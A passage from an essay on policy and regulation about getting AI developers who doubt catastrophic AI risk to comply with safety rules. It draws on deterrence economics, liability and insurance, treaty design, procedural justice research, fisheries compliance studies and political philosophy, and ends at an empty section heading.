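For a sincere disbeliever, *p* is zero, so the first term on the right is zero however large *L* is. The disbeliever complies only if *d* × *F* + *m* is at least *c*.

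In a hypothetical case, a safeguard costs $20 million, the regulator catches one violator in four, and complying brings no other gain. A company that disbelieves in the hazard will install the safeguard only if the fine is at least $80 million. Another company thinks there is a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost it $10 billion, and that the safeguard would remove 30% of that risk. It expects the safeguard to save it $30 million, so it installs it without any threat of a fine. It would do the same if it put the chance of disaster at anything above about 0.67%. Market access can lower the fine needed to make the disbeliever comply. If compliance brought in $15 million of extra business, a fine of $20 million would be enough.

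Only the product of *d* and *F* matters in this condition, which suggests that a government could save money by inspecting rarely and punishing severely. Inspectors cost money, whereas a fine only transfers it from one party to another. If the regulator caught one violator in a hundred, it would need a fine of $2 billion to make the disbeliever comply. Becker saw limits to this approach. People who like taking risks respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, and the studies he cites found that pattern for seven serious crimes. Judges and juries may also hesitate to convict when the punishment is very harsh, and no company can pay a fine larger than what it owns.

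### The ceilings in California and the European Union

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier AI, sets a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Legislators had reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the expected penalty for a violation is at most $250,000. To deter the disbeliever in the example, the attorney general would have to be able to prove 80 violations and win the maximum for each. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a single incident that does more than $1 billion in property damage, a thousand times the maximum penalty for a violation.

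The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. *Article 101*, as it stood in July 2026, lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. At the same one-in-four chance of detection, the expected penalty would be €75 million, well above the cost of a safeguard priced at about €20 million. The actual fine is likely to be below the maximum, because the Commission has to consider the gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel it.

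Sincere disbelief affects liability differently under the two laws. The Commission must find that a provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Disbelief in the hazard is probably no defense, because a company can neglect a legal duty whatever it thinks of the reason for it. California prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A chief executive who sincerely calls the risk negligible meets the good-faith requirement. The attorney general would then have to argue that the belief was unreasonable, which would bring the dispute about the hazard into court.

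Companies may still comply with California's law. Publishing a safety plan and reporting incidents may cost far less than $20 million, and a developer that publicly breaks the law may lose customers or staff. But a $1 million fine could not by itself make a developer that doesn't believe in the hazard pay for an expensive safeguard.

### Why believers also spend too little

In the compliance condition, *L* is the company's own loss. When a disaster would mostly hurt other people, even a company that believes in the danger will spend too little to prevent it. Becker treats crime as one case of the wider problem of activities that impose costs on people who have no say in them. Suppose the disaster in the example would cost the rest of the world $1 trillion. Society should then be willing to pay about $3 billion for the safeguard. The believing company would still pay no more than $30 million,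 because it can lose only $10 billion.

The table gives the smallest fine that would move each company, with the same one-in-four chance of detection and no other gains.

| Cost of the safeguard | Fine needed for the believer | Fine needed for the disbeliever |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | None | $80 million |
| $100 million | $280 million | $400 million |
| $1 billion | $3.88 billion | $4 billion |

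As safeguards become more expensive, the difference between the company that believes in the hazard and the one that doesn't almost disappears. This is probably the best argument for relying on incentives. If most of the harm falls on outsiders, a regulator has to threaten a self-interested believer with nearly as large a penalty as a disbeliever, so it gains little by persuading anyone.

The argument depends on the company caring only about its own losses. People who think AI could kill everyone usually also count harm to their families and to strangers, and some employees have given up large sums to warn about it. For a company run by such people, *L* is much larger than $10 billion, and persuasion is worth more than it appears from the table.

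But competition can discourage compliance. In *Regulation and Regulatory Processes*, a survey of research on how companies respond to rules, Coglianese and Kagan (2007) report that firms hesitate to take on costly compliance unless they expect the regulator to catch rivals who don't comply. They quote a rule of thumb from Chester Bowles, who ran US price controls during the Second World War. About 20% of firms would obey any regulation, 5% would resist it, and the other 75% would go along as long as they believed the 5% would get caught.

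### Liability and insurance

A government can make companies pay for the harm they cause instead of fining them for breaking a safety rule. Liability raises *L*, because the company must count other people's losses as its own. This corrects the believer's underspending, at least for losses up to the value of the company. It has no effect on a sincere disbeliever, who multiplies any loss by a probability of zero. Jensen Huang favors relying on existing liability law, but a developer as certain as he is that the world won't end in 2030 would expect accepting liability for that outcome to cost nothing.

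Lawsuits also come late. Coglianese and Kagan point out that people can sue only after they are harmed, and must then gather evidence and hire lawyers, whereas regulators try to prevent harm and pay for the investigation themselves. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and even a successful lawsuit would recover only part of the loss from a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the developer.

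Compulsory insurance could remove part of this difficulty by replacing the company's estimate of the danger with an insurer's. Suppose a government requires developers to carry $10 billion of cover, and an insurer thinks there is a 1% chance of having to pay all of it. Ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit, the premium would be $100 million. If the safeguard removes 30% of the risk, the insurer can lower the premium to $70 million for companies that install it. A company that thinks the danger is imaginary still has a reason to install the safeguard, because it costs $20 million and saves $30 million in premiums. This discount is part of *m* in the compliance condition.

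The law has to make the insurance compulsory, since a company that sees no danger would not buy it. Even then, the company will look for the cheapest policy, which an insurer that shares its disbelief is likely to offer. An insurer that put the probability at 0.1% would give a discount of only $3 million, too little to pay for the safeguard. Insurers usually estimate risks from past claims, but there have been no AI catastrophes, so they would have to rely on the same expert judgments that range from zero to well above 10%. An insurer also cannot lose more than its capital, so it has little reason to charge for losses beyond that amount.

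An insurer also has to check that the safeguard exists and works. Didion Milling apparently never took the dust samples it had promised its insurer. Insurance could still be useful for accidents that are large but survivable, where several insurers could compare incident reports and correct their prices over time.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

States are harder to bind, because no higher authority can fine them. They join treaties voluntarily and can leave them, so the economist Scott Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 1999) that a treaty has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that each state finds it worthwhile to join and comply given what the others do. Many shared dangers resemble the prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by leaving the work to others, although all would be better off if everyone did it. In *Self-Enforcing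 International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) had already shown with two mathematical models that self-enforcing treaties can achieve little when many countries share a resource.

Trade restrictions can give a state a reason to join a treaty even if it does not believe in the hazard. Suppose, in another invented example, that obeying a treaty costs a state $9 billion and that members refuse to trade certain goods with outsiders, which costs an outsider $2 billion per member. With four members, a state that disbelieves in the hazard loses $8 billion by staying out, so it does not join. With five, it loses $10 billion, so joining is cheaper. A state that believed in the hazard, and expected its own participation to bring it $2 billion of safety, would join once there were four members.

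The decision to join is now a *coordination game*, in which each state wants to do what enough of the others are doing. The game has two stable outcomes: all states join, or all stay out. A minimum participation clause, under which the treaty takes effect only after a set number of states have ratified it, can help them reach the better outcome. In the example, a clause requiring six members would protect early signatories from paying before joining was worthwhile. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, use a three-stage game to explain why states accept such clauses even though each has an incentive to free-ride (benefit without contributing). In their model, the clause holds together the states that join, but others stay out.

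Side payments lower the threshold for joining. If members gave a reluctant state $4 billion, it would join once there were three others instead of five. Barrett attributes Russia's participation in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, to a surplus of emission allowances. But each rich state would prefer that another provide the money. Barrett therefore argues that where states must enforce a treaty with credible threats, side payments alone barely increase the cooperation it can sustain.

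The threat works only if states believe it. Cutting off trade also hurts the members who do it, and a harsher punishment usually hurts them more, which makes it less credible. The threat is more credible when members gain from excluding outsiders. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, for example, kept production of ozone-depleting chemicals from moving to countries outside the treaty. Barrett argues that a threat strong enough to make states join will also make them comply, because the worst a cheating member can do is behave like an outsider.

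International trade law shows how this can work on a government that does not accept that it did wrong. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes how the United States kept its 2002 tariffs on imported steel after the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a closely contested state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. Barrett warns that enforcement is easier in trade, where an injured country can retaliate against one offender, than with a global danger, where everyone benefits from protection and many states have to share the burden of punishing.

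Barrett thinks that sanctions are acceptable only against free riders. Some countries contribute to a problem but have no interest in solving it, and he doubts that forcing them to pay would be fair. A government that sincerely disbelieves in a hazard will say it is one of them. Compensating it for the cost of compliance would answer the complaint, and Barrett credits the Montreal Protocol's payments to developing countries with making its sanctions seem fair. But offering compensation also gives governments that privately fear the hazard a reason to feign doubt.

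A gentler version rewards members instead of punishing outsiders. *Earth stewardship* describes the economist William Nordhaus's suggestion of a climate club, whose members would give one another trade benefits that non-members could not get. To an outsider, losing a benefit may seem much the same as a penalty, but a government that doubts the hazard can probably accept a benefit without appearing to give in to a threat.

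### What inspectors cannot see

Incentives work only on behavior that someone can observe. Coglianese and Kagan describe two Dutch pollution taxes that illustrate this. Well-regarded local water authorities enforced a 1970s tax on harmful industrial discharges, and pollution fell sharply. A tax on farmers' use of manure achieved far less, largely because the authorities had trouble monitoring many small farms.

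Officials can easily tell whether an AI developer has published a safety plan, but they will find it much harder to tell how thoroughly its researchers looked for dangerous behavior before reporting that they found none. A developer that doesn't believe in the hazard but faces a fine therefore has an incentive to put effort into the plan and little into the search.

A larger fine may not help if a company can avoid it without reducing the risk. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the company can satisfy the inspector with documents that cost $2 million and reduce no risk. The believer still prefers the real safeguard, because it costs $18 million more and saves $30 million in expected losses. The disbeliever chooses the documents, and raising the fine from $80 million to $8 billion doesn't change that choice, because both options avoid the fine. The regulator has to get better at distinguishing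 empty documents from a real safeguard. If it had a 5% chance of exposing the documents as empty, it would need a fine of $360 million to make the disbeliever choose the real safeguard.

New Zealand's government set performance standards for buildings and let builders decide how to meet them. According to Coglianese and Kagan, many builders experimented with cheaper and less suitable materials, which apparently satisfied the specific standards for structural strength that inspectors could check. But the standards did not clearly cover protection from wet weather, and parts of many new buildings developed mildew and began to deteriorate.

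Regulators sometimes require companies to find their own hazards. In nearly every developed country, food processors must identify the points where contamination could occur, take measures to prevent it and keep records of their monitoring. Inspectors then have to judge the company's analysis as well as its paperwork, which takes different skills from checking records. This approach is least reliable with companies that don't believe in the hazard, because they have little reason to search carefully. Protecting whistleblowers, as California's law does, can make it more likely that someone inside the company will report a search done only for show.

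### When a fine becomes a price

Penalties may also weaken people's other motives for obeying a rule. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. The centers closed at four in the afternoon, but some parents arrived late and a teacher had to stay with the children. The researchers recorded late arrivals for four weeks, then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centers for parents who came at least ten minutes late. The fine was 10 shekels per child, less than $3 at the time, compared with a monthly fee of about $380. The other four centers had no fine. After twelve weeks the researchers removed the fine and kept recording late arrivals for four more weeks.

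Before the fine, the six centers averaged 8 late arrivals a week each. The average was about 16 during the fine and nearly 19 in the four weeks after its removal. The centers without a fine began at 10 a week and gradually fell to just over 8.

Many readers have concluded that parents felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Psychologists and economists call this *crowding out*, because payment displaces a sense of duty. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that does not involve guilt. Parents had not known what would happen if they were late too often, and some may have worried that the center would exclude their child. When the fine appeared, they learned that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. This would also explain why lateness did not fall after the researchers removed the fine.

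Later research gives reason for caution. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described a similar situation to people recruited online and asked how they would behave. Respondents expected to be late less often when there was a fine, and the researchers did not find the predicted change in moral attitudes. This does not refute the original result, since what people expect to do in an imagined situation may differ from what parents actually do. But the field study covered ten centers and used a tiny fine, and Gneezy and Rustichini themselves suggest that a very large one might have stopped lateness altogether.

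The explanation about information seems more relevant to AI companies than the other one. A developer that fears unknown consequences, such as losing permission to operate, may behave more carefully than one that knows the fine for a violation, and California's law states the fine in advance. A developer that disbelieves in the hazard has no sense of duty for a low fine to weaken, except a general respect for the law.

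Research on businesses supports parts of both views. Coglianese and Kagan cite several studies in which companies complied more after inspectors had visited and penalized them. In a comparison of pulp and paper mills in several countries, pressure from neighbors and the public was the main reason many mills went beyond the legal requirements. Even so, companies usually needed regulation with a credible threat behind it before they made very large investments, because competition pushed them to keep costs down. But in Australian nursing homes, fear of inspections and penalties did not explain which homes complied. The best explanation was how strongly the chief nurses and their staff felt a duty to follow the rules. American home builders likewise ranked their general duty to obey the law, which the compliance condition leaves out, well above fear of fines.

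## The view that fair procedure earns obedience from people who disagree

The American home builders who put their duty to obey the law above their fear of fines had a motive that does not depend on believing in a hazard. Tom Tyler, a social psychologist, has long studied where that sense of duty comes from. He argues that people will follow a rule they dislike if the authority behind it hears their side, stays neutral, explains its decisions and treats them with respect. He calls this treatment *procedural justice*. If he is right, a regulator could get a company to obey even though its leaders still think the danger is imaginary, and with smaller fines than it would need if the company weighed only the financial consequences.

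### Tyler's study of Chicago

The best-known evidence comes from Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). In the spring of 1984, interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents and asked about their opinions of the police and courts, any dealings with them in the past year, and how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering. A year later, they interviewed a random 804 of the same people again, so Tyler could see whether those who had changed their opinion of the authorities had also changed their behavior.

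People who considered the authorities legitimate were more likely to report obeying the law, regardless of how likely they thought they were to get caught. Whether they saw the authorities as legitimate depended largely on whether they thought the police and courts used fair procedures. They cared less about winning than about having honest, neutral officials who let them state their views.

Tyler's findings are less encouraging for rules against a disputed hazard than for the laws he studied. His *Obeying the Law in America* ranks personal morality above legitimacy as an influence on compliance. Most people obey the law against drunk driving partly because they think drunk driving is wrong. A mill manager who is sure that corn dust cannot explode sees nothing wrong with leaving it on a beam, so he lacks this stronger motive. Tyler's respondents also had little reason to dispute the facts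 behind the laws he asked about, such as the danger of speeding.

Rorie, Simpson and colleagues list six elements of Tyler's definition of a fair procedure in *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*. Officials should give people a voice, treat like cases alike, avoid bias, show respect, allow appeals and use the most accurate information possible. The accuracy requirement raises another difficulty, because sincere disbelievers will probably think that any body that finds the hazard real has failed to meet it, even if it listened politely. The right of appeal may matter more to them, because it offers a way to correct what they see as a mistake.

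In *Understanding Legal Compliance*, a largely admiring review of Tyler's book, Hamilton (1991) warns that other causal models might fit the Chicago data equally well and that the results from the repeated interviews most need replication. Hamilton also doubts that fair procedure works however high the stakes. Authorities can use it to placate a discontented public for a time, but people who are short of food will not be satisfied with a chance to speak about the shortage. Likewise, a company may accept a requirement to install a $20 million safeguard after a fair hearing but fight a rule that would close its main business.

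### Whether fair treatment causes the obedience

Dozens of later studies linked fair treatment, legitimacy and compliance, but according to Trinkner (2019), the great majority were surveys that measured all three at once, so they cannot show which came first. People who already respect the police may judge the same traffic stop more kindly, and people who obey the law may have more pleasant dealings with officers. The surveys also record how people felt about their treatment, which may differ from what the officers did.

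The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep made these objections in 2017 and concluded that nobody had shown that fairer policing makes people more law-abiding. Tyler replied that experiments in other fields were sufficient to justify reform, according to *Recent Publications on Procedural Fairness Summer 2017* (2017). *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (Nagin and Telep, 2020) reviewed the newer studies and still found no good evidence that procedural justice causes compliance. It did find encouraging signs that training changes officers' attitudes and that community policing with elements of procedural justice improves public opinion of the police. Nagin and Telep's deeper objection is that family, community and history shape people's views of authority over a lifetime, so one courteous encounter is unlikely to change them.

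Randomized trials have given mixed results. Drivers in Queensland, Australia, thought better of the police when officers followed a respectful script at roadside breath tests. A similar trial in Scotland made drivers' opinions slightly worse. Posch used the Scottish data and several online experiments to examine the intermediate steps, and concluded that procedural justice does affect legitimacy. In 2022 David Weisburd and colleagues reported a trial at 120 high-crime places in three American cities. Where officers had intensive training in procedural justice, recorded crime fell by 14% relative to the comparison places, but residents did not rate the police as significantly more legitimate. The training seems to have reduced crime, though perhaps not in the way Tyler's theory predicts.

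*Nurturing regulatory compliance*, by Kristina Murphy, Tyler and Amy Curtis (2009), bears more directly on disbelievers. It used surveys about taxation, welfare and policing to distinguish respect for an authority from respect for the law it enforces. Fair treatment was more closely associated with compliance among people who questioned the law than among people who accepted it. This is consistent with the view that fair procedure earns obedience from people who disagree, but the evidence again comes from surveys, and doubting that a tax is just is different from doubting that a danger exists.

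### Farmers and environmental managers

Evidence from regulated businesses is thinner. Winter and May found that awareness of the rules played a critical part in Danish farmers' compliance, alongside calculation, duty and social pressure. Some farmers evidently broke rules they did not know or understand. Disbelief could make this worse, because a farmer who thinks a rule is pointless has little reason to study it. Winter and May also found that formality from inspectors helped up to a point. In an earlier analysis of Danish farm inspections, in *Håndhævelse og efterlevelse af regulering*, May and Winter (1999) found that agencies' enforcement choices mattered more than their inspectors' personal styles. A regulator that trains its inspectors to be courteous may therefore gain less than it expects.

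Rorie and colleagues tested Tyler's theory on American companies. They wrote to several thousand people with environmental responsibilities at work, and 717 of them, about 12%, logged in to an online survey. Each read short stories about a manager and estimated the chance that they would act as the manager did. In some stories the manager broke the law, by ignoring an official order to comply, mislabeling hazardous waste or releasing a toxic substance into a waterway. In others the manager did more than the law required.

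Overall, respondents' views on legitimacy and fair procedure had little effect on their answers. However, people who thought one should obey a law even when it goes against what one believes is right were less likely to say they would ignore the compliance order. That belief made no significant difference to whether they said they would mislabel waste or release the toxin. Rorie and colleagues suggest that legitimacy matters more when a manager is already dealing with a regulator than when nobody is watching. If so, fair procedure has the least effect where disbelief does the most damage, such as inside a duct or during an unsupervised safety test. The evidence is limited because respondents were imagining what they would do, and the survey asked about their general attitudes instead of how any regulator had treated them.

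### Fishers who reject the science

Fishing is the closest measured case of people who must obey rules based on science they reject. Government scientists estimate how many fish of a species remain, and officials use this *stock assessment* to set catch limits. *Lost in translation* (2023) reports that fishers commonly dispute the assessments, especially when a stock declines and strict limits follow. Fishers have their own evidence from their daily catches, but a low estimate also costs them money, so honest disbelief and self-interest are hard to separate.

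Hatcher, Thébaud and colleagues interviewed 69 skippers in one region of England for *An investigation of factors affecting compliance with fisheries regulations* (1998). They found that 84% thought quotas did not conserve fish stocks, but fewer than 60% thought quotas would fail even if everyone obeyed them. So about a quarter of the skippers blamed the failure on cheating by others. Fifty skippers admitted landing more than their quota in the previous year, and twenty of them had exceeded it by 25% or more.

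Just over half the skippers accepted that European Union membership obliged the British government to limit their catch. But roughly three-quarters disagreed that they should obey quotas they thought ineffective or unfair. Many seem to have accepted the government's right to make rules, but not a duty to obey these quotas.

In Hatcher and colleagues' statistical model, skippers were more likely to comply if they thought they would be caught, expected a large fine, or felt a duty to obey even unfair quotas. They were less likely to comply if they thought their peers were cheating. Skippers who felt involved in managing the fishery complied more, which supports Tyler's emphasis on voice, although the link could also arise because skippers who already obey the rules are more willing to attend meetings. Whether a skipper believed that quotas worked made no significant difference. This is weak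 evidence that belief doesn't matter, because nearly everyone held the same opinion and the model had fourteen explanatory variables for fewer than seventy people.

In New England, distrust and weak penalties occurred together. King and Sutinen (2010), in *Rational noncompliance and the liquidation of Northeast groundfish resources*, drew on a 2007 survey of fishers, managers, scientists and enforcement officials. They estimated that fishing illegally earned a midsize trawler an extra $5,500 per trip. The chance of detection was 32.5%, and 33.1% of detected violations led to a penalty. With an average settlement of about $10,800, the expected penalty was only $1,166. Boats took an estimated 12–24% of the total catch illegally, up from 6–14% in the 1980s. Most of the catch was still legal even though the gain from cheating was nearly five times the expected penalty, probably in part because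 fishers felt a sense of duty and pressure from neighbors. King and Sutinen thought these restraints had weakened because many fishers considered recent decisions unjustified and the targets for rebuilding the stocks arbitrary.

The fishers' distrust is sometimes reasonable. According to research quoted in *Fisheries Management* (2024), managers of Gulf of Maine cod have failed to prevent overfishing every year since 1981, even though reported catches routinely stayed within the limits. Either the limits were too high or boats were catching more than they reported. Neither explanation supports a higher limit, but both give fishers grounds for doubting the assessments. Scientists also stopped using some data from fishing boats because constantly changing regulations had distorted catch rates, and fishers then felt they no longer had a say in the process.

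This distrust also deprives regulators of information. In *Distrust as a Driver of Survey Nonresponse*, Conley, Ardini and Werner (2026) asked 1,696 vessel owners in the northeastern United States why they had ignored a voluntary survey of their business costs. Of the 272 who replied, 43% selected a statement that they did not trust the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the agency that regulates them. Some blamed it for offshore wind farms, which it does not license. The angriest owners may have been the most likely to reply, but the result is still a concern for a regulator that needs candid reports from people who doubt the hazard.

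Joint research may help by giving doubters a part in producing the evidence, not just a chance to comment on it. Scientists and fishers in the northeastern United States have worked together since the early 2000s, with some crews recording catches and sea conditions for use in stock assessments. The University of York's *Lack of trust muddies the water* reports that British fishers who had worked with scientists and managers trusted them more, though fishers who were already more trusting may have been more likely to volunteer.

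A say in making the rules may not by itself secure compliance. Gezelius and Hauck, in *Toward a Theory of Compliance in State-Regulated Livelihoods*, compared fishing communities in Norway, Canada and South Africa and identified three motives for compliance: fear of punishment, support for the law's content, and respect for the legislator's authority. They trace the second motive to citizens' power to influence the law, and the third to their identity as citizens of the state. People who disbelieve in the hazard do not support the law's content, so respect for the legislator's authority matters most for them. That respect is likely to be weak in a multinational company that regards the regulator as foreign.

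### Why more information may not persuade

Agencies often respond to disbelief by explaining the science more clearly. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that this can fail because of *cultural cognition*, people's tendency to form beliefs about risk that match their group's values. He classifies people by whether they favor hierarchy or equality, and whether they favor individual freedom or collective responsibility. People who value free enterprise tend to doubt environmental dangers, since acknowledging them would justify restrictions on business.

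In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012), Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues surveyed 1,540 American adults and found that the gap between cultural groups was wider among people who knew more science and were better with numbers. If ignorance caused the disagreement, the gap should have been narrower among them. Kahan's explanation is that one person's opinion about the climate has almost no effect on the climate, but an opinion that their group rejects can lose them friends. People therefore have a reason to hold their group's view, and those who reason well are better at defending it. This explanation fits the head of an AI company less well, because that person's beliefs do affect the hazard, although colleagues and investors can also penalize a change of mind.

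People also judge a claim about risk by who makes it. Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman showed people a fictional scientist with excellent credentials and varied his position on a disputed risk. People were far more likely to consider him an expert when he held the view common in their group. In an experiment on a vaccine against the sexually transmitted human papillomavirus, people with opposing values disagreed less when they heard an unexpected argument from someone who seemed to share their values. Doubters in the AI industry might listen more to an engineer who opposes most regulation than to a campaigner who has always wanted it.

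The basic pattern has held up better than Kahan's explanation of it. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff (2017) found in national survey data that educated Americans were more politically divided on climate change and human evolution, but not on genetically modified food. In his best-known experiment, Kahan and his colleagues found that people who were good with numbers misread a table of results more selectively when it concerned gun control. But Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no such association with numerical ability in a large sample of Americans.

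James Druckman and Mary McGrath (2019) object that most experiments do not show why someone rejects an expert's warning, which may be to protect a group identity or because they have good reason to distrust that expert. Information also has some effect. In a 27-country study published in 2024, telling people how widely scientists agree about climate change slightly increased belief in it and worry about it. That method is less useful for AI because experts disagree about the danger.

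### Postures and the enforcement pyramid

A regulator that can't persuade a company that a hazard is real still has to decide how to treat the company. Valerie Braithwaite, an Australian social psychologist, studied the attitudes that nursing homes and taxpayers take toward an authority, which she calls *motivational postures*. One person can hold several at once.

| Posture | Attitude to the authority | How a sincere disbeliever might behave |
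|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Its system is worthwhile and deserves support | Obeys a rule that seems mistaken and argues for its repeal |
| Capitulation | It has the right to decide and is best not provoked | Does what inspectors ask and nothing more |
| Resistance | It is unfair or heavy-handed | Contests decisions and complains of bad treatment |
| Disengagement | Its opinion does not matter | Ignores letters and stops reporting |
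| Game-playing | Its rules are there to exploit | Relabels the activity to escape the rule |

Braithwaite groups resistance, disengagement and game-playing as forms of defiance but thinks they need different responses. People who resist still care how the authority behaves, so fairer treatment can win them back. People who have disengaged or are playing games have stopped caring about its approval. *Bending rules or grudgingly accepting them* (Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2016) describes interviews with 35 Swedish fishers that used similar ideas of acceptance, defiance and social distance. The researchers suggest that social scientists monitor fishers' attitudes as regularly as ecologists assess fish stocks. A regulator of AI companies could monitor their attitudes too, and might notice a company moving from argument to disengagement before it breaks any rule.

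In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed an *enforcement pyramid* to handle the whole range. At its base is persuasion, where regulators should do most of their work. If persuasion fails, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then civil penalties, criminal penalties, license suspension, and finally loss of the license. When the company cooperates, the regulator moves back down. Companies that want to do right never face the heavy penalties, but everyone knows they exist. The letter of recommendations that OSHA sent Didion Milling was an attempt at persuasion with no stronger step to follow it.

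*The regulator-regulatee interaction* (Dupré, Etienne and Le Coze, 2007) describes cooperation working well at a French chemical plant that had gone 22 years without a recorded accident and more than ten without an official warning. Inspectors did not punish violations that the company reported itself, and the company gave them real safety studies instead of "ritualistic compliance", which is similar to paper compliance. But the plant's American owner was strongly committed to safety and often went beyond French law. Inspectors sometimes summarized the company's studies without examining them critically, which did little harm there but could be disastrous with an owner who saw no danger.

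The pyramid has two problems when companies sincerely disbelieve in the hazard. Persuasion at the base usually appeals to a shared purpose, but these companies dispute that purpose, so the regulator may have to appeal to their respect for law instead. Moving up the pyramid also takes time, which is acceptable for leaking drains but not for a single act that could cause an irreversible catastrophe. For such acts, a regulator would have to start near the top, for example by requiring a license in advance.

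Christine Parker (2006) found a further problem in Australian competition law, which she called the *compliance trap*. Business leaders who did not think price-fixing was seriously wrong saw heavy penalties as persecution and lobbied politicians to restrain the regulator. Tougher enforcement can therefore weaken the political support it depends on. A regulator that penalizes AI companies for ignoring a danger they consider imaginary could easily provoke the same reaction.

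### Whether a state may coerce people on a disputed fact

Even if fair procedure gets doubters to comply, they may still ask what right the state has to compel them. A company's leaders, for example, may have studied the evidence honestly and concluded that there is no danger. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in disputes over values, such as religious belief, but the dispute about AI is mainly over causes and forecasts.

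In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that on the most basic political questions, citizens should justify the use of state power with *public reasons*, which they sincerely think others could reasonably accept. A law that rests only on the truth of one religion fails this test. Rawls also limited the facts that people may rely on, allowing the conclusions of science "when these are not controversial". He knew that reasonable people can disagree about facts as well as values, because evidence is often complex and conflicting.

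No estimate of catastrophic AI risk is uncontroversial, so Rawls's restriction to uncontroversial premises seems to bar a government from relying on one. The government can instead rely on the weaker premise that informed people disagree and that some of them put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more. A doubter can accept this premise without sharing their fear, but may answer that widespread worry is not itself evidence. Still, someone who admits any chance of being wrong about human extinction has accepted a reason for some precaution, though not for an unlimited amount. Rawls's restriction also applies mainly to constitutional questions and basic justice, so it might not cover an ordinary safety standard.

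Gerald Gaus set a stricter test in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), requiring that each person subject to a rule have sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer it to having no rule on the matter. People's reasons can differ, and Gaus counts those they would recognize after a respectable amount of good reasoning, so no one can veto a rule through stubbornness alone. Two people who disagree about how much safety is worth can often find a rule that both prefer to none. This may be impossible when they disagree about the probability of harm, because someone who puts the danger at zero sees no safety benefit in a costly safeguard and will prefer no rule unless it brings some other benefit.

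Much then depends on whether the disbelief would survive good reasoning. If a company reached it by checking reassuring results less carefully than alarming ones, as Didion apparently did, it would carry little weight under Gaus's test. If careful experts still disagree, the doubter's objection stands. But the believer can reply that treating the absence of a rule as neutral already favors the doubter. Without a rule, the developer goes on doing something that the believer reasonably thinks could kill everyone, and nobody has justified that risk to the believer either.

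Democratic theorists such as Jeremy Waldron and Thomas Christiano avoid giving anyone a veto. They argue that people who disagree still need a common decision, and that giving each an equal say is the fairest way to reach one. A minority that disobeys whenever it feels sure treats its own judgment as worth more than everyone else's. On this view, a developer who loses the vote should obey and keep arguing. This is the philosophical counterpart of Tyler's theory, which describes when people feel obliged to obey rather than when they actually are.

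Voting seems better suited to values than to facts, because a majority can be wrong about whether dust explodes. David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) compares democracy with a jury, whose verdict on a question of fact has authority even when it is mistaken, because the procedure is fair and tends to reach the right answer. A defendant who knows he is innocent can still see why the guards should not release everyone who claims to be. The comparison suggests that a state may act on a disputed fact if it uses a procedure with a reasonable record of getting facts right, such as expert panels and open hearings whose findings legislators must respond to. But no procedure has a record of predicting unprecedented catastrophes, so a doubter can fairly ask why this one deserves trust. The democratic argument also does not apply between countries, because a government that doubts the danger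 has never agreed to accept the vote of another country's citizens.

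## Rules that believers and doubters can both accept

Two people who disagree about a danger can still vote for the same rule. Suppose a legislature is considering a rule that would make AI developers guard their models' weights, the files of numbers that training produces and that a thief could copy and run. One legislator fears that terrorists would use a stolen model to help them make a weapon. Another thinks that fear is fanciful but wants to keep American technology away from Chinese rivals. Both can vote yes. A government that can't persuade the doubters might do better to look for more rules like this one than to keep arguing about the hazard.

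### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on the reason

Sunstein (1995) named this kind of bargain in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*. He observed that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, while disagreeing about fundamental principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they turn to something more particular. Sunstein considers such agreements a source of social stability and a way for people with different outlooks to show one another respect. Such agreements can also pass Gaus's test, under which everyone needs a reason to accept a rule but the reasons may differ.

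Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy, where researchers worried about present harms were at odds with those worried about the long-term effects of advanced AI. They thought both groups could support norms for publishing research that others might misuse, regulation of military AI, and policies against AI-enabled disinformation. Because both groups wanted more safeguards, they were easier to reconcile than people who believe in a catastrophe and people who don't.

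Stix and Maas also describe how such agreements fail. An agreement may break down when a new question arises, because the parties have not worked out where it ends. The two legislators would probably disagree if someone proposed helping Chinese developers protect their models as well. A quick agreement on one policy may also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better one. And if the text is vague, saying for example that developers should ensure responsible AI development, the parties only appear to agree. Stix and Maas therefore recommend concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

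### Rules that produce evidence

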